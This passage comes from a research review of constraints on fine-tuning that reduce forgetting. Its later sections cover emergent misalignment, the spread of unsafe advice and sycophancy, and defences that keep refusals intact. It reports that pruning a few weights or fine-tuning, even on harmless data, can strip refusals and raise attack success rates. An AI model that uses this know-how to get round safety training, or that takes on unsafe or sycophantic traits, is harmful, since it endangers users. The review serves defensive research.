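| Data mixing | 40.7 | 69.1 | 40.8 | 83.8 | 40.7 | 86.1 |
| SPD | 40.5 | 71.3 | 39.4 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 86.1 |
| Freezing the bottom one or two layers | 39.7 | 69.9 | 37.5 | 83.8 | 37.8 | 86.1 |
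| LoRA | 39.6 | 67.2 | 36.5 | 83.2 | 38.0 | 85.9 |

Standard fine-tuning reduced the model's general ability by 6 to 8 points. EWC prevented 60% of that loss for Amharic and about 90% for the other two languages. SPD prevented 30% to 40% for each language. Freezing and LoRA prevented about a sixth for Amharic and almost none for the other two, and the model also learned Amharic much less well with LoRA.

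This order makes sense, because EWC uses maths and coding examples, while SPD uses only the translation gradient. But SPD lost at most 0.3 COMET points of translation quality, while EWC lost up to 1.0.

SPD worked best with λ = 2 for Amharic and λ = 5 for the other languages, while Tian and colleagues used 1 to 2.2 on images. At λ = 5, when a step triggers the test, SPD pulls the tensor back by five times the distance the step added, leaving it closer to θ0 than it was before the step. The model still learned to translate under this strong pull, which supports the idea that SPD mostly undoes movement the task doesn't need.

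Scholz and colleagues picked each method's settings using the same scores they report, and they give no spread over repeated runs, so differences of less than a point mean little. More seriously, none of their eleven methods pulls all parameters uniformly toward θ0. SPD and EWC both beat unconstrained fine-tuning, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from being selective. In the image tests of Li and colleagues, models trained with L2-SP, a uniform penalty, forgot almost as little as those trained with the Fisher-weighted penalty.

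### The larger model, and one unstable benchmark

The 8B model could already translate Spanish well. Standard fine-tuning raised its COMET score by one point but lowered its general average by 11.0 points. With EWC, the average fell by only 1.7 points. For Arabic, it fell by 8.3 points with standard fine-tuning and 0.7 points with EWC.

SPD scores much lower than EWC here, with a drop of 6.6 points for Spanish, but nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark, DROP, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The last column below averages the other seven benchmarks.

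| Method (Spanish, 8B) | COMET | General average | DROP | Other seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 67.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 36.4 | 58.6 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| SPD | 86.8 | 60.2 | 27.1 | 64.9 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| Data mixing, all of Tülu | 86.9 | 60.0 | 45.7 | 62.1 |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 87.0 | 54.3 | 31.2 | 57.6 |

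On those seven, SPD came within a point of EWC without using any old data. The Arabic run was similar, with 65.6 for SPD and 66.4 for EWC. For Spanish, LoRA's overall average was higher than SPD's only because LoRA did so well on DROP.

The DROP score is also surprisingly easy to restore. Adding 800 Tülu examples to a million translation examples brought it back to about 62. The fine-tuned models could probably still understand the passages but had stopped giving answers in the form the test expects. If so, this is an example of the fast suppression of behaviour that Luo and colleagues distinguish from the slow loss of representations. Nobody checked this explanation, and a user would notice the failure either way.

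EWC's advantage was broader on the small model. After Arabic training, the EWC model scored 55.1% on the instruction-following benchmark, slightly above the original model's 54.3%, while the SPD model scored 40.7%. SPD's performance relative to EWC may therefore depend on model size, though Scholz and colleagues also changed the data and translation directions between the stages.

SPD also used 60% more GPU time than standard fine-tuning, taking 18.0 hours on six GPUs compared with 16.9 hours on four. Some of the increase may come from having to store a copy of the pre-trained weights.

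### Instructions about the translation itself

Users of a translation model may want a formal tone, masculine or feminine forms for a person in the text, or a shorter translation that fits a subtitle. The original 8B model could follow such requests fairly well. None of the million training pairs included one, so Scholz and colleagues tested whether the model could still follow them after fine-tuning.

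| Method (Spanish, 8B) | Formality | Grammatical gender | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.6% | 51.5% | 75.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 56.1% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| EWC | 55.5% | 18.2% | 32.2% |
| SPD | 72.0% | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| LoRA | 59.1% | 16.4% | 24.0% |
| Data mixing with examples of formality and gender requests | 95.1% | 78.4% | 27.5% |

The formality score averages results on requests for formal and informal translations, so a model that ignores the request gets about 50%. EWC, which had kept nearly all of the model's general ability, did no better than standard fine-tuning on formality and gender. Its length score was slightly better, but when asked for longer Spanish translations, the EWC model wrote more text and translated worse, and its COMET score fell from 87.0 to 74.3.

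Because Tülu contains few such requests, EWC may have failed to identify which weights to protect. Scholz and colleagues tested this by estimating importance from 1,600 examples of formality and gender requests. The three controls averaged 34.8%, barely above the 32.3% of standard fine-tuning, and general ability suffered. They also found that each layer's total importance was nearly the same whichever data they used.

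They suggest that the translation gradients are the cause. Translation training hardly pushes the weights that maths and coding depend on, so a modest penalty can hold them. Control over tone or gender operates on translation inputs, so training pushes its weights at every step, and a fixed penalty fails to hold them, just as L2-SP fails under a steady push. But they didn't measure how far individual weights moved, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

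SPD kept more of these controls than any other method that saw no examples of them. For Arabic, it averaged 39.7%, against 28.9% for standard fine-tuning and 66.8% for the original model. The reason isn't clear. SPD doesn't resist a steady push either, so perhaps part of the damage came from noise and overshoot, which it does limit, or any strong pull toward θ0 may have had the same effect. Testing L2-SP at the same drift, as Tian and colleagues did on clip art, would help distinguish these explanations.

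Data mixing gave the best formality and gender scores, but only for requests worded as in training. When the training examples phrased the formality request differently from the test, the score was 53.8%, slightly worse than with standard fine-tuning. Mixing in examples of gender requests didn't help with formality either.

### Training on old data

Data mixing is a common form of replay, which means training on old or similar data alongside the new task. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the open model Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of new data, some of the model's original post-training data, and examples generated by the unmodified model. According to *MSSR* (2026), replay is often more practical than penalties on weights because it is hard to estimate reliably how important each of billions of weights is.

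Replay can use the ordinary loss, which trains the model to predict the next word of the old text. Alternatively, it can penalise changes in the model's predictions on that text, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(w) log(p₀(w)/p(w))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next word w, and p is the fine-tuned model's. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. It is zero when the predictions match.

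*Forgetting in Language Models* reports fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the small model in the translation tests, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's training data are not public, so the researchers replayed either a substitute from another open model or text that Llama generated when given only the marker that opens a document. With either source, a KL penalty almost completely removed forgetting on three knowledge benchmarks. Using the ordinary loss on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text.

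Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got a better result with the ordinary loss. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 1,000 examples from each of five writing tasks. They tested replaying ordinary web text and, separately, a KL penalty on the new task's data. The table shows averages over the models, with seven random seeds per setting.

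| Replayed examples per new example | Strength of KL penalty | Points lost on six general benchmarks | Points gained on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Plain LoRA lost 15 points even though it trained less than 0.5% as many weights as the model contains. The loss grew from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest. Replay removed about two thirds of the loss, with almost no drop in performance on the new tasks.

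The KL penalty on new data worked far better here than in the translation tests, where it saved only 2 of the 11 points lost for Spanish. The length of training may explain the difference, since the translation model was trained on a million examples that required it to change. Scholz and colleagues argue that such a penalty constrains the model's behaviour on translation inputs but not on other prompts.

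Researchers also disagree about how useful text written by the model itself is. Riemer and colleagues found it too repetitive to help much, but in *Forgetting in Language Models* it worked as well as real data. The two groups may have generated the text differently, so the sampling method could matter a lot.

Replay also needs a model with spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a six-million-parameter model could learn Spanish without losing English if it had previously trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but not if it had trained on 17,000, even with a KL penalty.

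Replaying old data during fine-tuning can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small models on web text and then on a small amount of maths, code or instructions. Without replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss. In Llama 3.1 8B models, replay raised accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay takes more compute, because a run that spends half its steps on old data needs twice as many steps to cover the new data.

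### Smaller steps when the loss is high

FINCH, the method in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), changes only the learning rate. It uses no old data and doesn't pull any weight toward θ0.

The reasoning starts from a single step of gradient descent. To first order, the step can change the log-probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the gradient. They prove that the gradient's length is at most a constant times the square root of the current loss L. The forgetting from one step is therefore at most roughly Cα√L, and FINCH holds this limit steady by setting

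α = κ/√L

where κ is a constant and L is a running average over recent batches. When the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, up to a fixed maximum. In the terms used for constraints, FINCH treats all weights alike and varies only with time.

The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW. Adam's step size hardly depends on the length of the gradient, so the proof doesn't explain why FINCH works with AdamW. A simpler explanation is that the loss is usually highest at the start, when large steps may do the most harm.

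The experiments covered two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and three tasks: facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. For each of the six combinations of model and task, the change was averaged over four general benchmarks. The table shows the sum of these six averages and the accuracy on the facts about invented authors.

| Method | General points lost, sum of six settings | New facts, Qwen | New facts, Llama |
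|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 61.9 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Uniform L2 penalty | 59.4 | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 75.6 | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| LoRA | 36.4 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Small fixed learning rate | 4.9 | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| FINCH | 3.9 | 83.3% | 84.3% |

FINCH forgot about as little as the small learning rate and learned the new facts as well as standard fine-tuning. This is an impressive result for such a simple change. But the L2 penalty used one fixed strength, 0.001, and WiSE-FT used only an equal mix, so their results are little evidence of how well a tuned uniform constraint would do. The baselines also didn't include EWC or SPD. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from zero, might give much of the same benefit.

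### Does choosing weights help when old data are available?

EWC and a KL penalty on old data are closely related. As Riemer and colleagues point out, the KL divergence for a small change in the weights is approximately a quadratic function of that change, with the Fisher matrix F as its coefficients:

KL ≈ ½(θ − θ0)ᵀF(θ − θ0)

EWC's penalty is a simplified version of this formula, fixed before training. If the old data are available throughout training, a KL penalty directly measures what EWC estimates. In the earlier classifier with a single weight, EWC's penalty was 0.10 for a change that raised the old loss by 0.64, while a KL penalty would have equaled that increase.

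One advantage of EWC is that it needs the old data only once. After that it stores two numbers for each weight, its importance and its pre-trained value, which takes 32 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per number. In the Spanish 8B test, EWC with 10,000 Tülu examples kept a general average of 65.1, while mixing in the whole Tülu collection kept 60.0 and took 53.5 hours instead of 16.9 on the same GPUs. So selecting weights can beat replay that uses the ordinary loss. Comparing EWC with a KL penalty on the same Tülu examples would be more informative, but neither Scholz and colleagues nor *Forgetting in Language Models* did this.

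Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with ordinary replay at an equal budget in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly medical text.

| Method | Change on medical questions | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random medical text | +0.2 | 3.5 |
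| Replay | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Fisher-selected medical text | +5.5 | 0.4 |

Replay seems to reduce forgetting more than EWC, but its lead comes from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Replaying general text raised that score 4.5 points above the original model's. On the other four benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 2.2 points with replay and 1.9 with EWC. The medical scores have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, so EWC's smaller average loss is also weak evidence.

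The method in the last row uses Fisher information to choose documents instead of weights. Zhao and colleagues compute the gradient each document would produce and weight it in two ways, one emphasising the parameters that matter most to the old abilities and the other those that matter least. They then pick documents whose gradients are large and varied under both weightings. When they stopped favouring large gradients on the important parameters, the drop in general benchmark scores grew from 0.4 to 5.0 points, although one might expect such gradients to cause forgetting. They take this to mean that the chosen documents reinforce what the model already knows. With 1 billion tokens chosen this way, the model learned more and forgot less than with 10 billion tokens of replay.

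## Does it matter for behaviour which layers may change?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a trait that later appears where nobody wanted it. A model trained on bad medical advice may start giving dangerous advice about home repairs, and researchers have found that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A constraint on fine-tuning would then have to preserve old abilities and also stop new traits from spreading.

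### How far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two traits into five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The first trait was unsafe advice, learned from answers about medicine or extreme sports. These included advice that a novice skateboarder start with flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The second was sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, learned from legal or medical questions.

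They then asked each model questions on the training subject and on others, such as cooking and cybersecurity, and had another language model judge which answers showed the trait. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to get many versions of each model, with the trait stronger in some than in others.

To compare the rates inside and outside the training subject, they used the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

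probit(rate outside) ≈ α + β × probit(rate inside)

The slope β measures how much the trait grows outside the training subject as it grows inside. If β is 1 and α is 0, the trait is equally common inside and outside it.

In each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 predictions were worse than using the left-out model's own average.

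Most training choices moved a model along the line without changing its slope. For example, a lower learning rate reduced unsafe advice about home repairs mainly because it reduced unsafe advice about medicine. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, and so did the slopes for different strengths of weight decay. Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects because the models learned less from their training, as in some of the LoRA experiments on forgetting.

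The weight-decay result is weak evidence about constraints, though. The standard run used 2,048 examples in batches of 16, which is only 128 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest decay tested, 0.1, would remove about 0.1% of each weight. The decay also pulled weights toward zero. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test L2-SP or any other pull toward θ0, so we don't know whether one would change the slope or only move models along the line.

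### Training only the last three layers

Training three consecutive layers and freezing the rest did change the slope. On Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the whole model for all ten pairs of subjects, with a median difference of 0.28. Across the five models, the last three layers gave a lower slope than the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. Training only early layers sometimes spread the trait more than training the whole model. When OLMo 3 learned unsafe medical advice, the slope for extreme sports was 1.15 when training only the first three layers, 0.82 when training the whole model and 0.69 when training only the last three.

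A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread. For spread from medical advice to home repairs, the pooled slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose both lines have an α of −1 (the real values may differ).

| Unsafe rate on medicine | Unsafe rate on home repairs, slope 0.63 | Unsafe rate on home repairs, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
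| 16% | 5% | 9% |

The shallower line is better only once the model has learned the trait well. Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar when they paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three, matching them so that their rates inside the training subject were nearly equal. Training the last layers gave a lower rate outside the subject in 63% of the 1,450 pairs, with a median difference of only 2 points. Among the 376 pairs where both runs had an inside rate of at least 50%, it gave a lower outside rate in 94%, with a median difference of 28 points. Three quarters of the paired runs came from Qwen2.5-14B. These pairs compare early layers with late ones, so they don't show how much training the last layers lowers the outside rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning at the same inside rate.

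The choice of judge greatly affected the rates of unsafe answers but not the pattern across layers. On the same half a million answers, the main judging method marked 25% as unsafe, while a stricter one from earlier work marked 4%. The first layers still gave a steeper slope than the last under every method tested.

For sycophancy, by contrast, training the first or last layers gave roughly the same line, on which the rates for subjects inside and outside the training data were about equal. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that the model behaves on other subjects as if they were part of the training data.

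Nobody knows why depth matters for unsafe advice. One idea is that certain layers hold features that many subjects share. A test of this idea left the weights unchanged and added a vector to one layer's activations to push the model toward unsafe answers. The vector worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so the test doesn't explain the fine-tuning result.

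Useful skills may also spread less when only late layers are trained, which is a drawback for anyone who wants good OOD accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Again, the slope was lower when the trained layers were deeper.

Training only three layers is a hard selective constraint, with the layers chosen before training. The result is evidence that where a model changes can matter separately from how much it learns. It doesn't show that a selective penalty such as SPD would have the same effect, because SPD lets any layer move as long as the new task keeps pushing it away from its pre-trained values.

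### Freezing the parts that produce refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this refusal behaviour even when the new data are harmless. The usual measure is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Because the model already knew how to refuse before the later fine-tuning, an obvious defence is to find the weights that produce refusals and freeze them.

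Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2 7B Chat that matter for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They scored each weight on both kinds of data by multiplying it by its loss gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, and picked out the weights that scored high only on refusals. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate to close to 100%, while average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

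Freezing the weights that refusals depend on gave only limited protection. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. With 10 training examples, freezing two thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the rate fell only from 94% to 89%, and freezing half the weights made no difference. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. So even if removing a weight shows that refusals need it, freezing it protects them only if changes to other weights can't override it.

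Freezing whole layers seemed more promising. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies consecutive middle layers that distinguish harmful requests from normal ones, such as layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3 8B. It reports that freezing these layers during fine-tuning, a method called SPPFT, largely preserves refusals.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this kind of defence more severely. In each of six models, they found the depth at which restoring the original model's internal state brought refusals back, and froze every layer up to that depth. This helped on several models when only a few harmful examples had accidentally got into the training data. With about a hundred, it failed on all six, because the unfrozen layers above learned to produce the harmful answers. Freezing the published middle layers worked no better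 than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* used ordinary instructions and data with hidden triggers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Freezing seems to protect a model when the new data do little to discourage refusals. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also cites earlier findings that freezing safety regions alone is not enough. It describes work in which random changes to the weights within a certain region left safe behaviour intact, while fine-tuning moved the model outside that region. This gives some support to limiting how far the whole model drifts.

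### Freezing directions instead of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, attribute the failures to selecting individual entries of the weight matrices. Knowledge about refusals is spread over many entries in each matrix, so fine-tuning can overwrite it by changing the entries that remain free.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.6 and 0.2, and harmful requests always give it the input (1, 1), so its output is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If we freeze the first weight and training raises the second to 0.5, the output becomes 1.1. If we instead freeze the sum of the weights, training can still change their difference, for example by moving them to 0.8 and 0, but the output for harmful requests stays at 0.8.

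WSR-Tune, the method of Kim and colleagues, runs harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model. For each matrix it protects, it records the inputs and finds the main directions in which they vary. It rewrites the matrix in terms of those directions and scores each new coefficient by the size of its gradient on the refusals. It then freezes the top 10% and trains the rest.

In a first test on a safety-trained version of Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 53.8%, averaged over plain harmful requests and three ways of disguising them. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.7% with 10% frozen.

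The next table comes from a larger comparison, in which the models learned school mathematics or, for Llama 3.1, harder competition problems. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and task data, and penalises drift. SN-Tune freezes neurons that matter for safety.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: attacks | Llama 2 7B: task | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: task | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks | Qwen2.5 7B: task |
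|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% | 9.3% | 12.1% | 3.6% | 67.3% |
| Lisa | 10.0% | 14.4% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| SN-Tune | 27.2% | 39.0% | 54.4% | 13.6% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 2.7% | 70.8% |

WSR-Tune offers the best balance here, though ordinary fine-tuning hardly harmed Qwen. SN-Tune did worse than no protection. This is surprising, because freezing some weights shouldn't make the rest much more harmful. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may partly explain this result.

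Lisa comes closest to a uniform constraint. On Llama 2, it halved the attack success rate but lost two thirds of the accuracy on the new task, as one would expect if its penalty was too strong. On the other two models, it lost little or no accuracy. These results don't show how L2-SP would do, since Lisa also trains on safety data.

A separate ablation on Llama 2 7B Chat suggests that the change of coordinates matters less than the paper's argument implies. Freezing the important weights in the original coordinates lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy on the task. Changing the coordinates as well lowered it to 6.9%, with 39.0% accuracy. Most of the reduction in attack success therefore came from using gradients on refusals to choose which weights to freeze.

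### Constraining weights and activations together

In the example with two weights, the output stays at 0.8 only if harmful requests keep producing the input (1, 1). Training the earlier layers can change that input, as Aguilar noted of frozen neurons. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their method around this problem in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*.

They consider a layer that multiplies its input h by its weights W. If fine-tuning changes both by small amounts, the change in the layer's output is roughly

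W0 Δh + ΔW h0

where W0 and h0 are the original values. (They also multiply by the slope of the layer's activation function.) With W0 = 2 and h0 = 1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.2 through the input and 0.1 through the weights. A constraint on the weights of this layer controls only the second term. A constraint on activations for a set of reference prompts controls the first, but it leaves the weights free to respond differently to other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that a method needs both constraints.

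This is a good argument against protecting a few layers while the others move freely, but it applies much less to a uniform constraint. For a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if earlier weights have changed, so holding every layer near θ0 limits changes to both the layer's weights and its input, although small changes can still add up over many layers.

The CWAC method removes from each gradient the directions that harmful prompts use in a layer, so the layer's response to those prompts stays nearly unchanged as long as its inputs stay the same. To hold the inputs steady, CWAC also uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. At every step, CWAC runs some harmful prompts through the model and penalises changes in the features linked to refusals.

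Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on harmless data covering sentiment, news topics and school mathematics. The table averages their results over the four models. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe.

| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy, all three tasks | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.3% | 87.2% | 76.6% |
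| Lisa | 35.5% | 74.0% | 49.1% |
| Freezing safety layers (SPPFT) | 25.3% | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| CWAC | 13.7% | 87.5% | 77.2% |

Freezing the middle layers more than halved the harmful score but lowered mathematics accuracy by 26 points. CWAC did better on both measures. It also uses much more information, because it needs harmful prompts throughout training, whereas freezing needs them only to choose the layers. The weight part and the activation part of CWAC each beat most of the other methods when applied alone, and the combination had the lowest harmful score on all four models.

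Mixing harmful examples into the sentiment data for Llama 2 7B widened the gap. With 5% harmful data, the harmful score was 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 40.9% with frozen layers and 10.5% with CWAC. With 50%, the scores were 82.0%, 64.9% and 30.8%. CWAC therefore also becomes less effective as the share of harmful data grows, though it starts from a much lower score. It also needs a well-trained sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train.

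### Constraining only a few words

A constraint can also apply to only some of the model's outputs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, started with a KL penalty that covered every possible next token. They report that a weak penalty failed to preserve refusals and a strong one prevented the model from learning the new task. Tian and colleagues made the same criticism of L2-SP's pull on the weights.

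Their remedy, PACT, penalises changes only for the 50 tokens most closely linked to refusals. To find these, they compared a chat model with its base model and ranked tokens by how much more likely the chat model was to use them when answering harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but". When they raised the scores of all 50 tokens in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

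The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B was then fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, to sort news articles by topic. Each row from the third onward adds one component to the row above, and the last three columns show attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Constraint | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 83.7% | 52.0% | 95.0% |
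| All tokens equally | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Stronger for the most important tokens | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| Corrected reference predictions | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Correction fades later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Selecting the tokens helped only modestly. The largest single improvement on HarmBench, 41 points, came from correcting the reference predictions. These come from the original model and are supposed to be safe, but the earlier words of a harmful training answer make that model less likely to refuse at the next word. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the original model makes when it sees the answer so far without the request.

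The uniform penalty in this test lowered accuracy by less than a point, so it was too weak. Wang and colleagues show only this setting in the comparison, and a stronger uniform penalty might have closed part of the gap. A uniform penalty with the corrected reference would have been an even fairer baseline.

There was also little damage to prevent when the training data were harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on news topics alone raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.0% to 8.0%. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmless data of the same kind raised the harmful score to between 39% and 65%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues used small LoRA updates with a low learning rate, so the difference may come from the training settings as much as from the models.

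### Conflicting advice about layers

The recommendations about which layers to train or freeze depend heavily on what each study measured.

| Work | What it favours | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | training only the last three layers | spread of unsafe advice to other subjects |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | earlier layers, for a steeper slope | reading skill on other kinds of text and in other languages |
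| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | freezing a band of middle layers | refusals after ordinary instructions or data with hidden triggers |
| Lee and colleagues | freezing from the first layer up to at least the middle, but only against accidental contamination | refusals after training on harmful examples |

Training only the last three layers also freezes the middle ones, so the first and third rows are compatible, but the other conflicts remain. In image models, the first layers were the best ones to train for noisy pictures or adversarial attacks, and in surgical fine-tuning the best block to train depended on the kind of change. In the translation tests, freezing the bottom layers of a language model did little to prevent forgetting.

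Part of the disagreement is about goals. Out-of-distribution accuracy and the spread of a trait both depend on how far learning generalizes beyond the training data, but developers usually want higher accuracy and less spread. If the training data contain examples of a useful skill and a bad habit, freezing the early layers may limit both.
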